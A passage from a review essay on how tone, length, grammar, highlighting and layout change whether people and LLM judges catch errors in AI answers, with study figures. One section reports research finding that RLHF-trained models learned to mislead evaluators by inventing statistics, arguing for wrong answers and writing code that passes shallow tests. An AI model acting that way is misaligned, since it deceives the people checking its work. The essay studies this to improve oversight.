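Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, came much closer to keeping the content the same. They asked Microsoft's Copilot in Bing eight yes/no medical questions in July 2023 and used its answers, four of which were wrong. In some copies they changed only the opening "Yes" or "No", replacing it with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

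The experiment included 404 crowd workers in the United States. One group saw the AI answers without any expression of doubt, two groups each saw a different kind of phrase on a random half of the answers, and a fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet before giving their own answer to each question.

The accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues report can serve as detection and false alarm rates. People who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected a wrong answer, which counts as a detection, while rejecting a correct answer and getting the question wrong counts as a false alarm. The values of d′ and c below come from those averages and are approximate.

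| Answer shown | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, "I'm not sure, but" | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, "It's not clear, but" | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

People missed more errors when the answer expressed no doubt, with a detection gap of about 8 points in the first-person group and 15 in the impersonal group. But they also rejected fewer correct answers. In the first-person group, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was almost the same with the phrase expressing doubt as without it (1.29 and 1.26), as we would expect if doubt mainly changes how readily people reject an answer. In the impersonal group, d′ was lower with the phrase (0.91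 against 1.18), so there is no sign that doubt helped people tell right from wrong there either.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and four wrong answers are too few to represent errors in general. But the preregistered comparison pointed in the same direction. Overall accuracy barely differed between answers with and without the phrase. It was 75.7% with the phrase and 73.6% without it in the first-person group, and 70.3% and 69.4% in the impersonal group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

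Comparing the groups gives more support for expressing doubt. The first-person group answered 72.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw any doubt, a significant difference. The first-person group also rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any. Seeing occasional doubt may have made people more careful with every answer. But this improvement may be chance, because the impersonal group did not show it on answers that expressed no doubt.

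The phrases also seem to have led people to check more. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. In the impersonal group, people took 2.23 minutes per question with the phrase and 1.84 without. This partly supports the idea that people check less when nothing looks wrong, although the extra checking did not clearly make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

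People who saw the AI's wrong answers without any expression of doubt got only 33.0% of these four questions right, compared with 64.7% for people who saw no AI answers. Even when the wrong answers came with an expression of doubt, people did worse than those who saw no AI answers.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues leaves two gaps. First, "I'm not sure, but it seems" not only sounds less assertive than "Yes" but also makes a weaker claim, so a sensible reader would treat it as a warning. Participants had no way of knowing that the phrases were assigned at random and carried no information about accuracy. Second, the experiment compared ordinary answers with hesitant ones and did not include a version that sounded unusually sure of itself.

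Its participants all lived in the United States and worked in English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied heavily on model answers in every language tested, though at significantly different rates. It also finds that models often express strong certainty when they are wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) similarly concludes that models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers. So in everyday use, most wrong answers are probably unhedged.

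### Confidence labels beside right and wrong answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment, run in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or wrong, for at least 30 seconds. The wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, miscalculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

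About four-fifths of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence. One group saw a label under the answer, another saw a speech bubble there, and a third saw a percentage (85% or 30%). A fourth group saw source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a note that few sources gave the same instructions.

| | Average rating of accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
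| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The sign of confidence changed the ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did, and both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The main lesson may be how poorly people told correct answers from wrong ones, even though one of the three pairs included a fivefold error in a drug dose.

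Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, so high confidence seems to have raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. This again suggests that the cut-off moved. But the ratings of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.15 points, and if the four groups were about equal in size, a 0.11-point change in that difference would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance. Confidence could therefore have removed much of people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without producing a significant result.

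This experiment kept the answers more constant than Hosking and colleagues did, but most of its signs of confidence were outside the prose. The group that saw a change in wording also saw a new claim, because "Plant experts agree" describes the evidence for the advice. The experiment also collected ratings instead of asking people to mark answers as wrong, so it did not measure how often they caught errors.

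Once people learned whether the answer was right, those who had seen a confident wrong answer lost more trust in the chatbot than those who had seen an unsure wrong answer. A confident tone can therefore count against a model, but only if the reader finds out about the mistake, and raters who grade answers without feedback rarely do.

### When confidence backfires

Confidence does not always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether written statements were true, with the help of a fictitious AI lie detector. The statements described events such as car accidents and operations, and came with a reason the writer might have lied, such as a larger insurance payment. The analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten statements.

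The supposed lie detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Each verdict had a confidence score, from 50 for certainly truthful to −50 for certainly deceptive. People followed the accurate detector more closely than the inaccurate one. But the more confident a verdict was, the less closely people followed it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their involvement either worsened the detector's performance or did not change it.

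Some of this may come from the scale. Someone who always gives a cautious judgment near zero will be further from a score of −45 than from one of −5, even with no bias against confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest other reasons, namely that people tend to assume others are honest, may hesitate to accuse someone because of the social consequences, and overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

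The study does not directly contradict the experiments on factual answers, because it expressed confidence as a number beside a verdict rather than through the tone of an explanation. It also asked people about something they already had a view on. Most people think they can tell when someone is lying, but have no opinion on the starting dose of labetalol. An assertive answer may therefore have less influence when it contradicts what the reader already believes, and even less when accepting it means accusing someone.

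### Does training on human preferences make this worse?

If people object less to assertive answers, a model trained to please them might learn to sound sure of itself. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for this. At the same quality score, outputs from Llama 2 were more assertive than those from the larger Command model. Meta trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Cohere used preference scores to train Command, but not RLHF. The models also differ in size and training data, among other things, so the comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference.

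In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people usually checked the code.

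The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues report how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs, and the following detection rates are calculated from those figures.

| Task | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF |
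|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

To make the comparison fairer, these figures include only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. The training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators' overall error rate also rose in all three cases, for example from 42.9% to 58.5% for questions with the first reward. If about half of those answers were correct, approving every answer would have given an error rate of about 50%, so greater leniency alone would not explain the rise.

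The losses were large, but tone is only one possible cause, because training changed the content too. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programs passed more of the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set of tests. They were also less polished and harder to read, with more tangled structure and fewer separate functions. Some evaluators may have relied on tests because they could not follow the code.

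The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from an average of 540 seconds to 558. The errors had probably become harder to find in the time available.

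## Do length, grammar and layout change what people catch?

Wu and Aji varied the length and grammar of answers instead of their tone. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise. The answers were of six kinds, each written once in about 100 words and once in about 50. Most of the examples below come from answers to a question about dealing with stress.

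| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Exercise regularly, eat well, get enough sleep, meditate |
| One minor factual error | A single made-up name or wrong number |
| About three minor factual errors | Run a marathon, sleep for 10 hours, meditate with "John Zen" |
| About three major factual errors | Drink 10 cups of coffee a day, watch Netflix for at least 5 hours |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | "take deep breathes" |
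| Correct, with poor grammar | "get with plenty sleep" |

GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors it was supposed to include, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited it where necessary.

The judges saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie, but they didn't have to mark errors. Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and a group of 377 American crowd raters each judged all of them. A group of 20 expert raters judged a sample of 200. These experts had at least a master's degree and had attended two tutorials on the task, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the question.

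### From ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji summarised the choices with Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves. Each kind of answer counts as a player and starts with 1000 points. When two kinds meet, their ratings give the expected score of A as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − E), so an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. The final ratings depend slightly on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

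In the table, the rating of the 100-word version comes first and that of the 50-word version second.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
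| About three major errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Poor grammar | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

GPT-4, for example, gave the 100-word answer with about three minor errors a rating of 1206 and the correct 50-word answer a rating of 1096. Under the formula, that 110-point difference means the answer with errors should win about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

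### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that are too short or ungrammatical. The expected win rates show that this depends on the judge and on how serious the errors are. Every wrong answer in this table is about 100 words long and in good English.

| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
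|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 50 words | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| About three minor errors | 50 words | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| About three major errors | 50 words | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| One minor error | 100 words, poor grammar | 58% | 54% | 98% | 89% |
| About three minor errors | 100 words, poor grammar | 52% | 38% | 92% | 83% |
| About three major errors | 100 words, poor grammar | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

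The answer with a single minor error was the only one that all four judges rated above both kinds of correct answer. GPT-4 rated the answer with major factual errors above the one with poor grammar (861 against 771), while the experts clearly did the reverse (892 against 1108). GPT-4 also preferred a short correct answer to a long one with major errors, so it penalized bad grammar much more than brevity.

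The crowd raters favoured the wrong answer in every row, but mostly by small margins. They did not do much better when the answers matched in style. If both are about 100 words long and in good English, the correct answer is expected to beat the one with major errors only 59% of the time with crowd raters, compared with 83% with experts and 97% with GPT-4. Polish therefore can't be the main reason these raters failed to penalise errors. They may have read too quickly, since they could submit a choice after 20 seconds, and most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers.

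### Does length hide errors or make up for them?

A long wrong answer can beat a short correct one either because the judge missed the errors or because it gave more weight to the extra detail. Wu and Aji told the LLM judges to consider the level of detail, so preferring a longer answer is not a mistake in itself.

Their design helps separate these explanations because it includes correct and wrong answers at both lengths. If length only adds points, an error should lower the rating by about the same amount in long and short answers, but if length hides errors, it should lower the rating less in the long answer. The table shows how many points each kind of error took off the rating of a correct answer of the same length, with the 100-word version first.

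| Errors | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 17 / −32 | 25 / 65 | 67 / 108 | 55 / 55 |
| About three minor | 59 / 18 | 138 / 156 | 276 / 245 | 138 / 161 |
| About three major | 66 / 33 | 270 / 197 | 621 / 386 | 341 / 270 |

Every judge penalised major errors more in long answers than in short ones, which suggests that length compensated for the errors rather than hiding them. The results for minor errors are mixed. GPT-4 and the experts both penalised a single minor error less in the long answer, which could mean that they overlooked it more often in the longer text. But one error is also a larger share of a 50-word answer, so a judge who noticed it every time could reasonably penalise the short answer more.

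GPT-4's written explanations show that it sometimes noticed an error but gave more weight to other qualities. In one case, it compared a long answer about resolving conflicts at work with a short one in clumsy English. The long answer recommended the "Ollivander Method", which involves a magical solution and a trust-building ritual. GPT-4 recognised the name from *Harry Potter* and wrote that it "mildly affects the accuracy", but still chose the long answer for its more detailed advice. It also praised the answer's five-step technique, attributed to someone called Watson, as practical. If that name was also a planted invention, GPT-4 missed it.

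### How much weight the ratings can bear

An Elo rating measures how an answer fared against the other answers in the experiment, not how often its errors were detected. The win rates above are predictions from the ratings rather than counts of actual wins.

The experts' ratings are also much less certain than the other judges', because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, against 880 for the others. Wu and Aji defend the sample by citing the US Chess Federation's view that 25 games are enough to assess a player. By a rough calculation, however, the difference between two of the experts' ratings has a 95% margin of error of about ±150 points. Their preference for poor grammar over major factual errors, at 216 points, is larger than that. But their 49% for the long answer with minor errors could easily be 30% or 70%, and the difference between 270 and 197 points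 is too small to mean much.

The small sample probably also makes the experts look less decisive than they were. Ratings start at 1000 and spread out gradually, so after 33 comparisons they would have spread only about four-fifths of the way. But the experts did declare more ties, in 20% of comparisons, compared with 9% for the crowd and 5% for GPT-4.

Raters disagreed about individual pairs of answers much more than their average ratings suggest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, but only 0.08 between the crowd and the experts and 0.09 between the experts and GPT-4. The experts and GPT-4 both rated correct answers above seriously wrong ones on average, but they agreed on individual pairs only slightly more often than chance would produce.

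GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each kind instead of editing one answer, so the short version of a wrong answer may not contain the same errors as the long one. Some of the "minor errors", such as sleeping for 10 hours, are closer to doubtful advice than to false statements. Wu and Aji did not test answers with both factual and language errors, so their results show how judges weigh correct grammar against correct facts, but not whether people catch an error more easily in clumsy English.

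### Asking about accuracy alone

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Rating accuracy on its own should help when judges notice an error but let other qualities outweigh it, though it should do little about errors they miss. The table compares the expected win rates of wrong 100-word answers before and after this change.

| Wrong answer against correct answer | Crowd, overall → accuracy | Experts, overall → accuracy | GPT-4, overall → accuracy |
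|---|---|---|---|
| Three minor errors against 50 words | 59% → 60% | 49% → 51% | 65% → 28% |
| Three major errors against 50 words | 58% → 60% | 31% → 39% | 21% → 11% |
| One minor error against poor grammar | 58% → 52% | 54% → 52% | 98% → 64% |
| Three major errors against poor grammar | 51% → 52% | 22% → 34% | 63% → 22% |

GPT-4's ratings improved a great deal, which suggests that it had already noticed many of the errors but given other qualities more weight, although the new question may have prompted it to check more carefully. It still rated a correct answer in poor grammar lower for accuracy (1018) than an answer with one minor factual error (1120).

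The crowd raters' scores barely changed when they judged only accuracy. They rated a short answer with major errors (955) almost as high as a short correct one (963), as we would expect if they had missed the errors or not tried to find them. The experts' ratings also changed little, but the experts had less to correct, and Wu and Aji think the experts were already prioritizing accuracy.

Length still affected the accuracy ratings. Correct answers of 50 and 100 words should have tied, since neither contained planted errors, but the longer one had an expected win rate of 63% with the crowd, 69% with the experts and 56% with GPT-4. Some judges may have counted completeness as accuracy, although Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency.

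Factual errors can also lower ratings of language. When GPT-4 rated only the language, it scored correct 100-word answers at 1415 and those with major factual errors at 995, though both were in good English. This resembles the reverse halo effect that Hosking and colleagues saw in crowd raters.

GPT-4 did worse when a single prompt asked for all three ratings together. Its accuracy ratings put the correct 50-word answer below both the 100-word answer with one minor error and the one with spelling mistakes. The expected win rate of a long correct answer over a short correct one rose from 56% to 69%. Asking for separate scores may not be enough if the judge gives them all in one reply.

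GPT-4's accuracy ratings also give mixed evidence on whether length hides errors. Major errors lowered the rating by 406 points in long answers and 412 in short ones, so length did not hide them. But about three minor errors lowered it by 207 points in long answers and 301 in short ones, and a single minor error lowered it by 80 and 142. The smaller penalties in long answers could again mean either that GPT-4 missed more of the minor errors or that it sensibly judged the same number of errors to matter less in a longer answer.

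### Longer explanations and unearned trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed participants a question and a model's answer with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct rather than choose between answers. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

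The experiment that varied length had 179 participants, who each judged 40 answers. One group saw answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to multiple-choice exam questions, another saw answers from Google's PaLM2 to similar questions, and a third saw short trivia answers from GPT-4o. For each question, the model's answer stayed the same while the text around it came in three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM2 and 95 for GPT-4o, and the short ones had medians of 34, 24 and 24. The shortest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

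People thought answers were more likely to be correct when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still with a long one. Steyvers and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against none.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure here was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

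AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. These averages therefore correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference between them by about four to one.

So longer explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. But the participants were already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so longer explanations could not have made them much worse at it. When they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own choices on those questions were right 39% of the time. Length might mislead raters more when they know enough to catch an error.

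The longer explanations also changed the content by adding reasons that the short ones omitted, and a reader may sensibly treat reasons as evidence. When the answer was wrong, those reasons supported a false claim. Steyvers and colleagues show that people could not use the added reasoning to identify the wrong answers, but their experiment can't separate the effect of more words from that of more arguments.

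### Length and formatting in public votes

The most extensive evidence about what people like comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate each model's quality from its style. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Elo but estimates all the ratings together, and added four measures of style: length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The chance that model A's answer wins is then

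P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

where each β is a model's strength, z contains the differences in style, and γ contains the weight that voters seem to give each one. The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) beside one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 beside 20 gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

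Length had the largest weight, and the formatting features mattered much less. Style was related to the votes strongly enough that controlling for it changed the rankings of models from 2024. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini moved down, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B moved up.

These results do not show that style caused people to miss errors. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For instance, a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Controlling for style would then also remove some of the effect of real quality. The votes also record only a preference, so we can't tell whether voters missed an error or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway, and there is no reference answer for checking whether the winner was right.

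*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of human and LLM judges that found a "beauty bias", a preference for attractive formatting. That finding also leaves open whether layout changes what people catch, because someone could prefer attractive answers and still spot every error.

### Highlights, steps and diagrams

No published experiment seems to have given people the same wrong answer with and without headings or bullet points and counted how often they caught the error. The closest test of layout used highlighted text. *HoT* (2025) introduces a method that makes a language model highlight the important facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. The paper also had 63 students judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct.

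The researchers chose 60 correct and 60 wrong answers with highlights, then removed the highlights to make plain versions with identical wording. Each student saw only one version, judged 10 answers and had up to two minutes for each, without scratch paper or outside help. The values of d′ and c below are again approximate.

| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
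| Plain | 72.2% | 21.2% | 1.39 | 0.11 | 62 seconds |
| Highlighted | 54.8% | 15.5% | 1.14 | 0.45 | 47 seconds |

Highlights reduced the detection rate by 17 percentage points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±13 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance alone. The smaller drop in false alarms could easily be chance. Most of the change appears in c, meaning people became less willing to call an answer wrong. They also took less time and had a somewhat lower d′, as we would expect if they checked less. However, the sample is too small to establish a change in d′.

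The scoring rule may make the gap look larger than it was. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the answer as "incorrect", which counts as catching an error whenever the answer is wrong. The students who saw plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often. Timeouts can't explain the whole gap if they were equally common on correct and wrong answers. They could then have made up at most 21% of the plain group's responses, and removing that many would still leave a detection rate of about 65%. But students may well have run out of time more often on wrong answers, while searching for a mistake.

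Highlights also direct readers' attention. In one case, students accepted a wrong answer about an American football game in which a kicker scored three field goals in the last quarter. The model highlighted two of them and answered "two". A reader who followed the highlights would find both goals the model had counted and might never look for the third.

*HoT* argues that highlights could still improve people's overall accuracy, because models are usually right and people accepted more of the correct answers. If a model is right a share M of the time, then

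overall accuracy = M × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − M) × detection rate

Given these results, highlights raise people's overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of highlighted answers correctly and 78.2% of plain ones. But as in the earlier invented example, they would also miss more errors with highlights, despite the higher overall accuracy. Among 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, people would accept about 45 of the wrong answers with highlights and 28 without.

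Layout can also help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw nine solutions with a planted error and one correct solution, all in the same format. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong.

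| Format | Correct judgments | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three structured formats than with ordinary text, on both measures. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms, and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. But rejecting more solutions would not by itself help a student identify the wrong step, so the second column is good evidence that the formats helped people find the errors.

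It is less clear which feature helped. The structured formats coloured the quantities in the problem, put a summary of the problem beside the solution and let students move through the steps with buttons. Students could compare a number in the solution with its source more easily than in the plain version. Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same test result for differences in judgments, error location and time. At least some of these are probably copying mistakes, although the comparisons between individual formats have their own figures.

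Colour also helped in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) on searching for information with a language model. People relied too much on the model when it was wrong, but colour-coded highlighting designed to reduce this problem helped them detect errors. The result in *HoT* may have been the opposite because its highlights marked the facts that supported the model's answer, whereas a layout meant for checking can draw attention to places where the answer might be wrong.

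## Does expertise help people see past the presentation?

Experts usually catch more errors than crowd raters. Hosking and colleagues found many factual errors that their crowd raters had missed, and Wu and Aji's experts penalised major errors more than the crowd did. But neither study measured the detection gap separately for experts and crowd raters, so these results don't show whether polish affects experts less.

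The invented figures below show the difference.

| Hypothetical raters | Detection rate, plain | Detection rate, polished | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Experts who know more but are swayed as much | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Experts who know more and are swayed less | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

Both kinds of expert catch far more errors than the crowd in either style. But the experts whose catch rate falls from 80% to 60% miss twice as many errors when the text is polished, so a developer could not eliminate the effect of polish by hiring them.

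A small gap can also be misleading if the errors are very easy to catch. In the table, polish makes wrong answers seem about 0.59 standard deviations less dubious, both to the crowd and to the experts who are swayed as much as the crowd. If those experts had caught 98% of the errors in plain answers, the same shift would have left them catching 93% in polished ones. The gap would be only 5 points, even though polish swayed them just as much.

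Experts may also do better because researchers pay them more, give them more time or tell them to look harder. Crowd raters might improve as much under the same conditions, in which case effort rather than expertise would explain the experts' better results.

### How knowledge could narrow the gap

Suppose an expert recognises a share k of the errors at once and rejects those answers whatever their style, but judges the remaining answers as a crowd rater would. Then

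expert detection rate = k + (1 − k) × crowd detection rate

expert detection gap = (1 − k) × crowd detection gap

If k is two-thirds, the expert catches 80% of plain errors and 73% of polished ones (last row of the table). Knowledge narrows the gap because the expert doesn't need to rely on how the answer feels.

However, knowing the right fact is not enough to catch an error. Most people who fall for the Moses illusion know that Noah built the Ark. So k covers only the errors for which the expert recalls the right fact while reading, and polish might reduce that share too. Expertise might instead make people somewhat more suspicious of every wrong answer without making any of the errors obvious. Polish could then reduce experts' suspicion as much as anyone else's, and the gap could stay at 20 points.

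### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant brain information interferes with how people judge explanations. They used 18 psychological phenomena, each with a good explanation that gave a reason and a bad one that only restated the finding. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

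Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results of the original study, which tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts also rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

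Weisberg and colleagues analysed the three groups separately, so their results don't establish that experts are swayed less. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ, especially when one has only 48 people, as here. Väth and colleagues therefore tested the difference directly in a preregistered online experiment, in which 430 people at six levels of expertise gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation stayed the same.

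Their statistical model estimates how much the added sentence changed the odds of a higher rating. With expertise numbered from 0 to 5, the effect on the logarithm of the odds is

0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.223) / 1.454

which gives the following values.

| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating with neuroscience, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
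| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

For comparison, a good explanation had about twice the odds of a higher rating as a bad one. So among the least educated participants, an irrelevant sentence about the brain affected ratings more than whether the explanation was good or bad. In the model, the effect changes by the same amount from each education level to the next, so the values for individual levels are approximate, but the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

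Expertise did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, though. The difference between their ratings of the two did not grow significantly with expertise, and some academics gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3. The experts seem to have disliked the neuroscience in good and bad explanations alike. In signal detection terms, expertise changed how the added sentence moved the cut-off but did not clearly raise d′. The experiment may have been too small to detect an increase, since only 84 participants had a PhD or a more senior position in neuroscience or a related field.

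Another group of experts did much better. The 580 participants in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) had graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. These experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, according to Väth and colleagues. In Väth and colleagues' own experiment, the averages across all levels of expertise were 0.89 and 0.20, and ratings varied between the 18 phenomena about as much as between good and bad explanations. The ability to spot an empty explanation may therefore depend on the kind of expert and the material.

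They also report a classroom version in which 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Here the neuroscience did make good and bad explanations harder to tell apart, mostly by making the good one less appealing. However, the explanations covered only one phenomenon. Individual classes also gave quite different results, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

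### How well the neuroscience effect has held up

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that adding neuroscience to explanations had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople's ratings. One of the replications, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying, so the extra words alone can't account for the effect.

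*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a related experiment in which people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. That case is close to a style-conflict pair, and it is similarly unclear whether people missed the errors or noticed them but gave the neuroscience more weight.

The broader claim, that people like any explanation with jargon from a more basic science, is less secure. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with materials similar or identical to the original ones, such as irrelevant chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. The experiments did not reproduce the effect, and the paper suggests that it may be weaker than researchers had thought and may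 be changing over time. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) also finds little support for the idea that pictures of brain scans unduly influence readers.

Its argument about the pictures also applies to polished answers. An image can persuade people because it gives them relevant information, and responding to that information isn't a bias. The added sentences about the brain also made a claim, though one that didn't help explain the phenomenon, so a neuroscientist who marks an explanation down for including it is judging the content. The experts' resistance may therefore not extend to a confident tone or neat headings, which make no claim that a neuroscientist could recognise as irrelevant. The bad explanations were circular rather than false, so none of these experiments measured how often people catch a factual error.

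### A meaningless equation

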